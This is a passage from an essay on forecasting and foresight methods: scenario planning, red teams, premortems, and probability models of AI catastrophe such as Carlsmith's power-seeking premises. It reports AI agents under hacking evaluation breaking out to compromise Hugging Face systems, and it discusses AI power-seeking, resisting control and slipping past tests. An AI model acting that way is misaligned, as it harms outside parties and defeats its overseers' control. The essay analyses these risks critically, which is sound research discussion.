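| $2 to $2.75 | 0.75 | 178.75 |
| $2 to $6.15 | 4.15 | 114.15 |
| $2 to $12 | 10 | 10 |

The widest forecast range does best in a crisis and worst in a quiet year, so a single outcome can't show whether someone's ranges are too wide or too narrow. That takes a record of many forecasts, which most scenario planners don't keep.

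### Morgan and Keith's objection

In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, argued that scenarios often do the opposite of what planners intend. Projections of energy use and carbon emissions had a long record of overconfidence, and analysts commonly dealt with the uncertainty by writing a few detailed storylines without assigning them probabilities. Drawing on the psychology of availability and the conjunction rule, Morgan and Keith warned that such storylines seem more likely than they are and make it harder to think of other ways to reach the same outcome.

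Suppose a workshop writes a detailed story in which a price agreement collapses and oil passes $10, and the story has a 1% chance of coming true. Five other routes to $10 oil, including a war, each have a 3% chance, and no two of the six can happen together. Oil then has a 16% chance of passing $10. A reader who thinks only of the story might estimate 5% for both the story and the price rise, which is five times too high for the story and less than a third of the right figure for the price rise. Someone who judges the chance of an AI catastrophe by AI 2027's single storyline could make the same mistake.

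Morgan and Keith recommended working backwards from an outcome that matters to a decision. The analyst looks for as many ways to reach that outcome as possible and then estimates its probability.

Planners reply that this is a misunderstanding of the method, because scenarios aren't forecasts. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, who had both worked at Shell, wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that the company's scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), co-written by Shell economists, makes the same distinction. Wack wanted to change how managers understood the world, so that they would recognise a new situation when it came.

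This is a good answer to the complaint that a particular scenario didn't happen, but not to Morgan and Keith's complaint, which is about how scenarios affect readers' beliefs, whatever the writer intended. Shell's planners also didn't always keep to the distinction. By 1973 they had ruled out the futures without a disruption, and Wack writes that "we knew it would happen".

### Attaching questions to scenarios

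Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. For each scenario, planners write a set of short-term questions whose answers would suggest that the world is moving towards it. Forecasters then give probabilities, which can be scored, and update them as news comes in.

For their scenarios with a disruption, Shell's planners could have asked in September 1972 whether Saudi Arabia would announce a limit on its output before July 1973, whether American oil imports would rise by more than a fifth in a year, and whether another producer would nationalise a Western company's oilfields. Each question needs a deadline and an agreed source for the answer.

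A question is useful only if the scenarios imply different answers. Suppose a limit on Saudi output has a 60% chance of being announced in a world heading for disruption and a 20% chance in a world with enough oil. A planner who thinks the two worlds equally likely should raise the probability of disruption to 75% if the announcement comes:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

If Saudi Arabia doesn't limit its output, the probability should fall to about 33%. The planner can't count each question in the cluster as separate evidence, because one cause, such as a change of mood among producers, may settle several of them at once. The calculation also leaves out the catch-all for futures that nobody has described, and it's hard to say how likely a limit on Saudi output would be in one of those.

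The attraction for existential risk is that forecasters could get scores for predicting the signs long before any catastrophe. People would still have to judge whether the signs really lead to the catastrophe.

RAND, Kahn's old employer, has given governments related advice about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend using forecasts of when AGI will arrive to structure scenarios rather than as dates to plan around. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.

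Their distrust of single dates is understandable. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changing the wording of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even for the same definition.

Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. They suggest choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to cope with, then deciding in advance which observations would force a rethink, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without human help or automating more than half of AI research. They also want forecasters to estimate how the future would change under different policies, because a probability of 20% alone is little help to an official deciding what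 to do.

The triggers would make it harder for officials to explain away surprising news, which is an advantage over Shell's exercise. But an agency that followed the advice would still need probabilities, because it can't prepare for every plausible future, and deciding that a scenario is plausible enough to deserve money involves a rough estimate of how likely it is.

### Polyscene and the wars it found

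A workshop usually produces three to five stories, so it leaves most combinations of events unexplored. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program, Polyscene, that searches these combinations. An analyst first writes a model containing the starting situation, the actors' aims, and a list of possible events, each with its preconditions and effects. The analyst also names the drivers and sets a budget, which in their examples is the maximum number of events in a story.

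The program then finds every final combination of driver values that an acceptable story can reach within the budget, and returns one story for each. An acceptable story has connected events, actors with reasons for what they do, and no contradictions. It must also change something the organisation cares about and end in a way the organisation doesn't expect. Polyscene gives no probabilities and doesn't favour familiar futures over strange ones.

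In one case study, the actors were China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Each driver was whether a given pair of countries was at war, and the 15 pairs allow 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. The model had 65 kinds of event, and a script derived the countries' relations mainly from news coverage in the week before 1 January 2021. Limited to five events, Polyscene reached eight combinations, involving five different pairs at war.

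Three of those pairs had fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two (Iran-Ukraine and Russia-United States) had not, and neither had any of the ten pairs that Polyscene had left at peace. Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three that fought about 2% of the time.

Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because an informed person asked in January 2021 for the five most likely wars might well have named the same three. Russia had been backing separatists in eastern Ukraine for almost seven years, and Iran and the United States had exchanged strikes a year before. Polyscene's stories are also less convincing than the outcomes they lead to. In the story that leads to the Russian invasion, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support.

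The second case study concerned shipping routes and a manufacturer that depends on them. For the Suez Canal, Polyscene found a future in which container lines divert their ships, as they did from December 2023 after attacks in the Red Sea. It missed the factory shutdowns that followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because parts or materials were late. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock, which exceeds the limit of five events. Raising the limit to seven added no new outcomes.

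The program generated a scenario in which ships were diverted from the Panama Canal, as happened, but the cause in the scenario was a blockage and the real cause was drought. The scenario sent the ships around South America, whereas the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across Panama by rail. The program could not have produced that response with any budget, because its model contained no railway.

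### Foresight after the event

Abdelwahed and colleagues took some precautions against hindsight. They started from data available at the end of 2020, used an existing classification of political events, and drew the shipping events from earlier research. They used weeks in 2020 to set the thresholds for reading the political news. They did not count the March 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal as a success, because they had used it to set a threshold. They present the comparison with later events as an illustration, not as a separate test.

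But they made many other choices after the wars had begun. The six countries they picked included every side in three recent wars. Their shipping routes were Suez, Panama, the Strait of Hormuz and the port of Baltimore. Few people would have listed Baltimore in 2021, but in March 2024 a ship brought down a bridge there and closed the port. When checking the results, they also counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, although the model required hundreds of reported uses of force by each side within a week. Their knowledge of what had happened could have influenced the questions they set, though this doesn't mean that they adjusted the model until it gave the right answers.

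The results therefore show that the program can find such futures once someone has supplied suitable actors and events, but not that its users would have foreseen the wars. A set of stories also doesn't show how likely each one is. Every story must end differently from what the organisation expects, so the set for the six countries contains no future in which all of them stay at peace. A reader who mistook the eight outcomes for a complete list would conclude that war was certain.

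When scenario generation is automated, people need imagination to write the model rather than the stories. The search can find combinations that tired workshop participants would miss, but an analyst in 1930 whose model had no entry for splitting the atom could not have generated a nuclear war scenario with any budget. To test this properly, Abdelwahed and colleagues could now publish the model, the budget, the definitions and the full set of outcomes for the five years from January 2027. Regional specialists could write their own lists of the same length on the same day, and someone else could choose the countries.

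## Red teams and premortems after the September 11 attacks

On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report on the attacks, describes failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The report's summary called the failure of imagination the most important, as Fox News' *9/11 report urges communication* noted at the time. The commissioners wanted the government to make imagination routine, even bureaucratic, so that it wouldn't depend on one official having the right idea.

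### Warnings about aircraft as weapons

According to Defense Daily's *Sept. 11 Panel Challenges Ignorance of Threat Scenario*, senior officials told the commission that they had never conceived of airliners as weapons, although other people in the government had. In 1995 a man involved in a plot against airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, though nobody could corroborate this. That same year Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington, and the officials taking part found no clear way to stop it.

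In August 1999, the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among its scenarios. Its analysts thought this unlikely because hijackers who died in the attack couldn't bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea because they thought it was unrealistic and would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

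Several agencies had listed this kind of attack as a possibility. The FAA's analysts gave it too little weight because they misjudged what the hijackers would want, and listing more scenarios would not have corrected that. Officials also underestimated the scale. A week before the attacks, which killed thousands, Clarke urged the national security adviser to imagine the day after a strike that had killed hundreds of Americans.

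The relevant warnings are easy to find now because we know which ones mattered. Clarke told the commission that there had been at least tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and that a suicide hijacking would have seemed like one more speculative theory. He also admitted that the attacks would have happened even if the new administration had immediately followed all his policy advice.

### How a red team works

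A red team is a group assigned to think as an adversary, or to challenge a plan or judgement. After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks that begins with thinking as an adversary. Analysts work out how an enemy might attack, identify signs that would reveal the preparations, and collect intelligence on those signs, while other officials prepare defences. The 9/11 Commission found that the agencies had seldom applied the method to al-Qaeda, except to its efforts to get chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

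The commissioners described what a red team could have found. Al-Qaeda had never had anyone who was both willing to die and able to fly a large jet. To use such a jet as a weapon, it would probably have to train someone, so extremists learning to fly large jets would be a sign of the plot. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorists taking various kinds of aircraft training in Arizona. In August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota, and the CIA's director received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". But nobody had told the agencies to look for this sign, and the news had no effect on their warnings.

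Some invented numbers show why such a sign is useful. Suppose an analyst thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a plot like this is under way. If there is a plot, investigators have a 50% chance of finding a suspicious student pilot, and if there isn't, they have a 1% chance of finding one anyway. When they find one, the probability of a plot rises to

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.048

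or about 5%. The alarm is still probably false, but the danger is nearly fifty times as likely as before, which easily justifies a few phone calls. A scenario without the sign would have left the analyst at one in a thousand.

The CIA's director, George Tenet, created a permanent group called the Red Cell just after the attacks. Clement, in *The Early Years of Intel Integration*, dates its creation to 12 September, while The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* gives the 13th. According to an account quoted on the blog Isegoria, Tenet called two colleagues to his office around midnight on the 12th, which may explain the difference. He wanted contrarian thinkers, and most came from the CIA's analytical branch. They began with terrorism but later covered most of the agency's subjects, questioning its assumptions and writing unusual scenarios. In a February 2010 memo published by WikiLeaks, for example,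 they asked what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

Clement, a former senior manager at the agency, considers the group's role important, but there is no public record of how often its scenarios came true or changed a decision. Its writers are trying to make readers reconsider, so a scenario may be worth writing even if it never happens. This also makes it hard for an outsider to tell a useful Red Cell scenario from a merely entertaining one.

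### Team B

An earlier attempt to challenge the CIA's judgement is widely thought to have made it worse. In the mid-1970s, critics accused the agency of underestimating the Soviet Union. They had some grounds, because it had earlier predicted too few Soviet long-range missiles. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts, who became known as Team B, examine the secret evidence and write rival estimates. The historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, on Soviet aims and strategy.

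Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. The panel also looked for a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, found no working one, and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official who studied the exercise, found that most of the panel's specific claims about weapons were wrong. Pipes continued to defend the panel's account of Soviet intentions, which is harder to check than a count of bombers.

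Team B's organisers had deliberately chosen people who already took a darker view of Soviet power than the CIA did, and there was no team to argue that the CIA was too alarmed. The exercise could therefore correct the official estimate if it was too low, but could only make it less accurate if it was about right or too high. The CIA later found that its estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had exaggerated how quickly the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces. Some critics blame this partly on pressure from Team B, though it's hard to separate that pressure from other influences on the estimates.

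Someone who appoints a red team to attack a forecast of extinction must also choose what the team looks for. The estimate will probably rise if the team looks only for overlooked dangers and fall if it looks only for weak steps in the scenario. The organiser can therefore decide the direction of the correction before anyone has examined the evidence.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

An organisation can also appoint a devil's advocate, someone who must argue against the prevailing view even if they share it. The CIA considered this after the October 1973 war. On the day Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the CIA had judged in its daily bulletin that neither side seemed intent on starting a war. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, describes how the agency's new director, William Colby, then asked for an automatic challenge to every consensus.

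Colby's staff tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China specialists. One general suggested adding an openly artificial dissent to estimates that had passed unanimously year after year. But most of the senior intelligence officials the staff interviewed in 1974 opposed a permanent system. They said that a person playing a role drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role. One asked what policymakers should do with a dissenting view that the analysts had no reason to think correct. The staff noticed that managers preferred the options least likely to have any effect, and nobody set up the system.

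Experiments partly support the complaint about artificiality. In work published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups that had an assigned devil's advocate. Sincere dissenters led the others to think of more and better solutions. When people knew the dissenter was playing a role, they tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

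Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2002 with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. Groups usually look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than having someone play devil's advocate. But in a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they relied only on an expert's recommendation.

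Sincere dissenters can be wrong, as Team B's members were. The experiments measured how widely people thought and searched, mostly on short tasks, and sincere dissenters who all make the same mistake could still mislead a group. It would be safer to include both people who really think the official estimate is too high and people who really think it is too low. If nobody inside the organisation holds one of these views, an outsider who does is probably better than an insider pretending to.

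### The premortem

Most people find it awkward to criticise a plan that their colleagues have worked on for months. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem to make criticism part of the task. As he described it in 2007, the exercise goes like this:

1. The leader makes sure that everyone knows the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally be too polite to mention.
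4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Participants work alone first because the first speaker could otherwise steer everyone else. Taking turns makes it harder for senior people to dominate, and since everyone has to explain the failure, nobody looks disloyal for doing so.

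The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) describes a looser use of the idea. Stephen Casper and other researchers wrote a "pre-mortem" of an AI-assisted terrorist attack, which they define as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They expect the attackers to use either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. They hope to prevent the attack or, failing that, to help people discuss it sensibly afterwards. Their definition is precise enough for forecasters to estimate the probability of such an attack by a given date, but explaining how an attack might happen doesn't show how likely it is.

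Klein supported his method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, *Back to the Future*. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Many management guides have repeated this figure, but the study did not measure whether anyone's reasons were correct.

Mitchell and her colleagues studied how people explain events, varying separately whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave more reasons for events they had to treat as certain, and a larger share of those reasons were specific events rather than general conditions. When certainty was held constant, moving the event from the future to the past made little difference. A figure of 30% could therefore describe at most an increase in the number of reasons. The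 study also suggests that the useful part of a premortem is being told that the plan definitely failed, rather than imagining oneself in the future.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They gave 178 people a university's plan for a swine flu outbreak and asked how confident they were in it. Some then did a premortem, while others criticised the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only its cons, or did none of these. Confidence fell most in the premortem group. This is good evidence that a premortem can make people less sure of a plan. But the experiment didn't test the plan in a real outbreak, so we can't say whether the people who lost the most confidence in it judged it most accurately.

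### More reasons and better probabilities

A lower opinion of a plan is an improvement only if people were too optimistic to start with. Suppose that the teams in a company always give their projects a 20% chance of failing, and a premortem makes them say 40%. The average Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 1, depend on how many projects really fail:

| Projects that fail | Score when teams say 20% | Score when teams say 40% |
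|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Lower scores are better, so the premortem improves the score in the first company and worsens it in the second. Both companies might still get the same list of reasons from it and improve their projects by acting on that list, because a project manager can fix a weakness without knowing its exact probability.

Planners are usually too optimistic about their own projects, so a push towards pessimism is probably welcome in most offices. People who forecast extinction may not share this optimism. They often spend their working lives thinking about disasters, and in a premortem on civilisation they would do more of the same. The fault-tree and unpacking experiments suggest that naming more causes of extinction would make it seem more likely, regardless of the actual risk.

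One remedy is to run the exercise in both directions, as experiments on considering the opposite suggest. Forecasters could first assume that humanity has died out by 2100 and explain why, then assume that it is flourishing and explain that. They would write down their probabilities before the first exercise and after each one. If the order of the exercises greatly changed the final probabilities, readers would know that these depended more on the procedure than on evidence.

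### Role-play and fiction

Role-players have to respond to one another, so they may reach a situation that none of them would have imagined alone. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) compares ways of thinking about where AI may lead. He considers workshops, scenarios and role-play perhaps the most promising, provided they are realistic and use real data. This view led him and others to develop Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Players decide what to research and which agreements to make, and facilitators work out the consequences.

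In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues published lessons from 43 games held over four years. They reported that races between players tended to destabilise the game world, that players often reached international agreements which then proved fragile, and that computer security mattered a great deal. They believe, perhaps rightly, that the game helps people understand how complicated AI governance is. Their evidence is what the facilitators saw, and they did not compare players' forecasts or decisions with those of similar people who hadn't played. The games also can't provide independent evidence that AI races are dangerous, because the designers' beliefs about races helped shape the rules.

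Military planners have also turned to novelists. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that his worry about aircraft owed more to Tom Clancy's thrillers than to warnings from intelligence agencies. Clancy's *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with a pilot flying an airliner into the US Capitol. In 2019 France's defence ministry announced it would recruit science fiction writers to imagine threats that its own staff might miss. One of their published stories is about a pirate nation formed by people displaced by climate change.

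In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) argue that imagined scenarios can help planners if they concentrate on what an event would do rather than how likely it is. They cite Dark Winter, a June 2001 exercise in which former officials and others responded to an imaginary smallpox attack. It exposed conflicts between state and federal government and a lack of spare hospital capacity. These problems would matter in many epidemics, so the organisers didn't need to show that terrorists were likely to get smallpox.

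But a popular story can also draw attention away from more likely dangers. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. The focus on surprise attacks may have raised the risk of an accidental war, because preparing for them meant keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes.

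Avin points out that novelists and film-makers also have to entertain people, and they like to give an AI a body because robots are easier to show than software. Nobody holds them responsible if their futures mislead the public. Bostrom has a similar worry about good-story bias, and a defence ministry doesn't remove that bias by commissioning the story.

To keep stories realistic, Montgomery and Nelson advise writers to change as little about the world as possible and to avoid assuming technical breakthroughs. This would exclude many implausible scenarios, but it would also have excluded the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a writer who followed the advice in 2020 would have struggled to include the AI agents of 2026. The rule is better suited to planning next year's budget than to looking for risks over a century. Neither Montgomery and Nelson nor Avin offers a test of whether planners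 who read fiction make better forecasts afterwards.

### When a safety test causes harm

In the summer of 2026, AI systems caused harm outside the tests meant to measure how dangerous they were. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) mentions the best-known case. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The essay warns against extrapolating from this case because the test was unusual and had reduced safeguards.

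People had imagined something like it long before. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a paper on how hard it is to keep a powerful AI confined while people use it. Many people also knew that a safety test can cause an accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of its emergency power arrangements, and biologists had argued for years over whether experiments meant to help prevent pandemics might start one. A general list of AI risks from 2025 could easily have included a test that harmed outsiders.

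This doesn't show whether the people who planned the July test had listed the possibility, or what probability they gave it. They might have overlooked it, or they might have considered it and relied on their precautions, much as the FAA considered suicide hijackings and thought them a last resort. A red team or a premortem could have put the danger on the list, but a team that had already listed it would have needed a better estimate or a rule for stopping the test.

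Hindsight is already affecting how people describe the incident. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that the attack developed almost as an attempted AI takeover would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control. The comparison may help investigators decide what to look for next time. But he made it after the event, and treating people as obstacles and seeking full control are a large part of what defines a takeover.

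Blanchette and Vaast (2026), in *Cyber attacks?*, drew a more general lesson that September. They were responding to a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for developers to slow the growth of AI's abilities. They argue that AI agents adapt and find unexpected ways through tests, so developers who repair each weakness only after an accident will always be behind. They want developers to use any slowdown to build "anticipatory thinking" into testing and governance, meaning a structured effort to foresee unlikely failures that would do great damage. *The Anticipatory Paradigm*, a paper in AI Magazine, also calls for such thinking when evaluating AI systems.

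Their argument is reasonable, since a developer can't undo harm to another company by fixing the test afterwards. But it has the same problem as the 9/11 commissioners' call to make imagination routine, which is that foreseeing a failure achieves little unless someone then looks for signs of it and has the authority to act. Before a test begins, its planners could write a dated list of the ways it might harm outsiders, give each a probability, and name a person who can stop the test if a warning sign appears. If something went wrong, investigators could then check whether the planners had missed the danger or underestimated it.

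## Stories of AI catastrophe and stories of survival

To get a probability of catastrophe from a list of ways that AI could do harm, a forecaster has to decide how the items fit together. The forecaster can list everything that must go wrong for AI to ruin humanity's prospects, or everything that might save them, and multiply the probabilities. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took the first approach, and three philosophers took the second. Both results depend on which futures the forecasters thought to include.

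### Six conditions for a catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what they could do with power over people. Since power helps with almost any goal, he worries that systems with the wrong goals would try to get it and that people would lose control of them. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

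| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
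| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is the probability that all six are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. He set the third premise at 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone released them. The fifth is also at 40% because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still a long way from the end of human control, and governments might respond in time.

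He warns readers not to rely on the result. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. Raising the third premise to 60% and the fifth to 55% would be enough to double the original figure. After the progress of the past five years, a reader might also consider the first premise nearly certain, but setting that premise alone to 100% only raises the product to about 8%.

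### Catastrophes outside the chain

Carlsmith notes that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, or researchers might build one out of curiosity when there was little money in it. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases. His estimate also leaves out AI that helps some people dominate others, and AI that ruins the future without seeking power.

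One forecaster who reviewed the report put the six-premise chain at 30% and all existential catastrophes caused by AI at about 35% to 40%, so this reviewer gave the other routes 5 to 10 points. That is several times Carlsmith's allowance, but it covers more kinds of catastrophe. Nate Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also thought the chain missed some routes. In Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he mentions accidental releases and a general category of strange surprises. Carlsmith replied there that he didn't think missing routes made up anything close to half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, they would add less than 5 points to his original 5%.

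*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's chain of conditions that must all hold with a 2022 argument by Soares in which any one of several conditions can cause a catastrophe. A forecaster who uses the second kind of model has to search for more routes to catastrophe, and finding them will tend to raise the risk estimate.

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, a route that doesn't fit Carlsmith's chain. Companies and governments replace people with AI a little at a time, because it is cheaper or works better. Once firms no longer need workers and states no longer need taxpayers or soldiers, they have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to make them. No AI has to disobey anyone, and there may never be a trillion-dollar disaster that prompts a response. Carlsmith's fourth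 premise would then be false, but humanity could still permanently lose power.

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, which is in Carlsmith's bibliography, had already described people slowly losing influence over a world run by AI. Carlsmith deliberately left such cases out by limiting his report to power-seeking, so it would be a mistake to quote his 5% as the total risk from AI. Suppose a reader accepts the 5% but thinks that, if Carlsmith's chain of events doesn't happen, there is still a 10% chance of some other AI catastrophe. The total is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%, with 9.5 percentage points coming from catastrophes outside the report.

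### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares's other objection concerns the steps Carlsmith did include. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages and thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of getting through each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

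Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main complaint, which Kaufman (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that the probability of each stage must assume that the earlier stages have already happened. If Trump has won four stages, he is probably a stronger candidate than anyone thought, so he should be a favourite in the fifth. People find it hard to revise their beliefs this much for a success they are only imagining. Yudkowsky added that people overlook ways to skip a stage and tend to give middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

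Small errors also compound. If each of six probabilities is 10% lower than it should be, their product is 53% of the correct figure (0.9⁶).

Soares suspected that this explained Carlsmith's result. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about n steps will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's report contains both a six-step and a three-step version, and his 5% lies between the two figures. Soares's own probabilities for the three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he answered the six-step version on the same day, he got 69%. Although he knew about the fallacy, the longer list still lowered his estimate for the same catastrophe by eight percentage points.

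Carlsmith's three-step version gives about 5%, the same as his six-step one. He considered this a weak check on his estimate because he had tried to make his answers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps.

Critics of the term "fallacy" point out that multiplying is correct. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

so a wrong answer means that at least one of the probabilities was wrong, or that the event didn't need all three steps. They also complain that the label lets people dismiss an estimate without saying which step they dispute. Carlsmith adds that some stories really do need several unlikely things to happen. His example is someone who wins the lottery and is soon afterwards struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A forecaster would be right to multiply there, and merging the steps would only hide how unlikely the story is.

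Trump's nomination doesn't prove that 2% was too low in August 2015, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The claim that he would still be at best an even bet after winning four stages is easier to fault. The same test works on any chain, including the eight steps that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus multiplied in his criticism of AI 2027. For each step, a reader can imagine that all the earlier ones have happened, ask what they would show about the world, and judge the step again. Carlsmith seems to have found this useful. When Soares argued that AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to do far worse, Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of revising his fifth premise to reflect such a link.

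### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four stories in which humanity survives. In the technical plateau story, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival. In the cultural plateau story, humanity bans research into AI that powerful. In the alignment story, AI becomes that powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying us. In the oversight story, some of these powerful AI systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect such systems and switch them off.

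Humanity needs only one of these stories to come true, so a catastrophe requires all four to fail. If s₁ is the chance that the first story succeeds, s₂ the chance that the second succeeds when the first has failed, and so on, then

P(doom) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

The paper works through several examples, three of which give every story the same chance:

| Chance that each story succeeds | Chance that each fails | Chance of doom |
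|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.01% |

These figures illustrate how the method works and are not measurements. Cappelen and colleagues do conclude, though, that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Their argument is that each story faces serious obstacles, so nobody should give all four a 90% chance.

For humanity to survive because of a technical plateau, the plateau would have to hold even if AI systems learn to improve other AI systems. It would also have to stop developers from reaching roughly human-level AI, since millions of such systems in charge of factories and weapons could be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Sceptics argue that progress will stall because larger language models won't learn to plan and developers will run out of human-written data. Cappelen and colleagues think these problems might slow AI for decades, but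 are asking about the next few thousand years.

A ban would require agreement that AI is dangerous, and then cooperation between rivals who could each gain by continuing to develop it. The paper quotes Dario Amodei saying there was no emergency to unite people. He has since called for a slowdown, but that is far short of a ban lasting thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the more likely routes to a ban, and cite the effect of Three Mile Island on American nuclear power. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and this has not led to a general ban on the machines that cause it.

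Alignment requires only that AI have no reason to destroy humanity, not that it love humanity. But AI systems will probably compete with people for energy and other resources, and they may resist human control. If a company built an AI so indifferent to people that it left for space, its engineers would then try to build one that customers could use.

Oversight depends on fallible people and switches, and even a small risk of failure adds up over thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI to help with safety, but think new abilities will sometimes arrive before the safeguards. If a system proves safe, developers may also treat that as permission to build a more powerful one.

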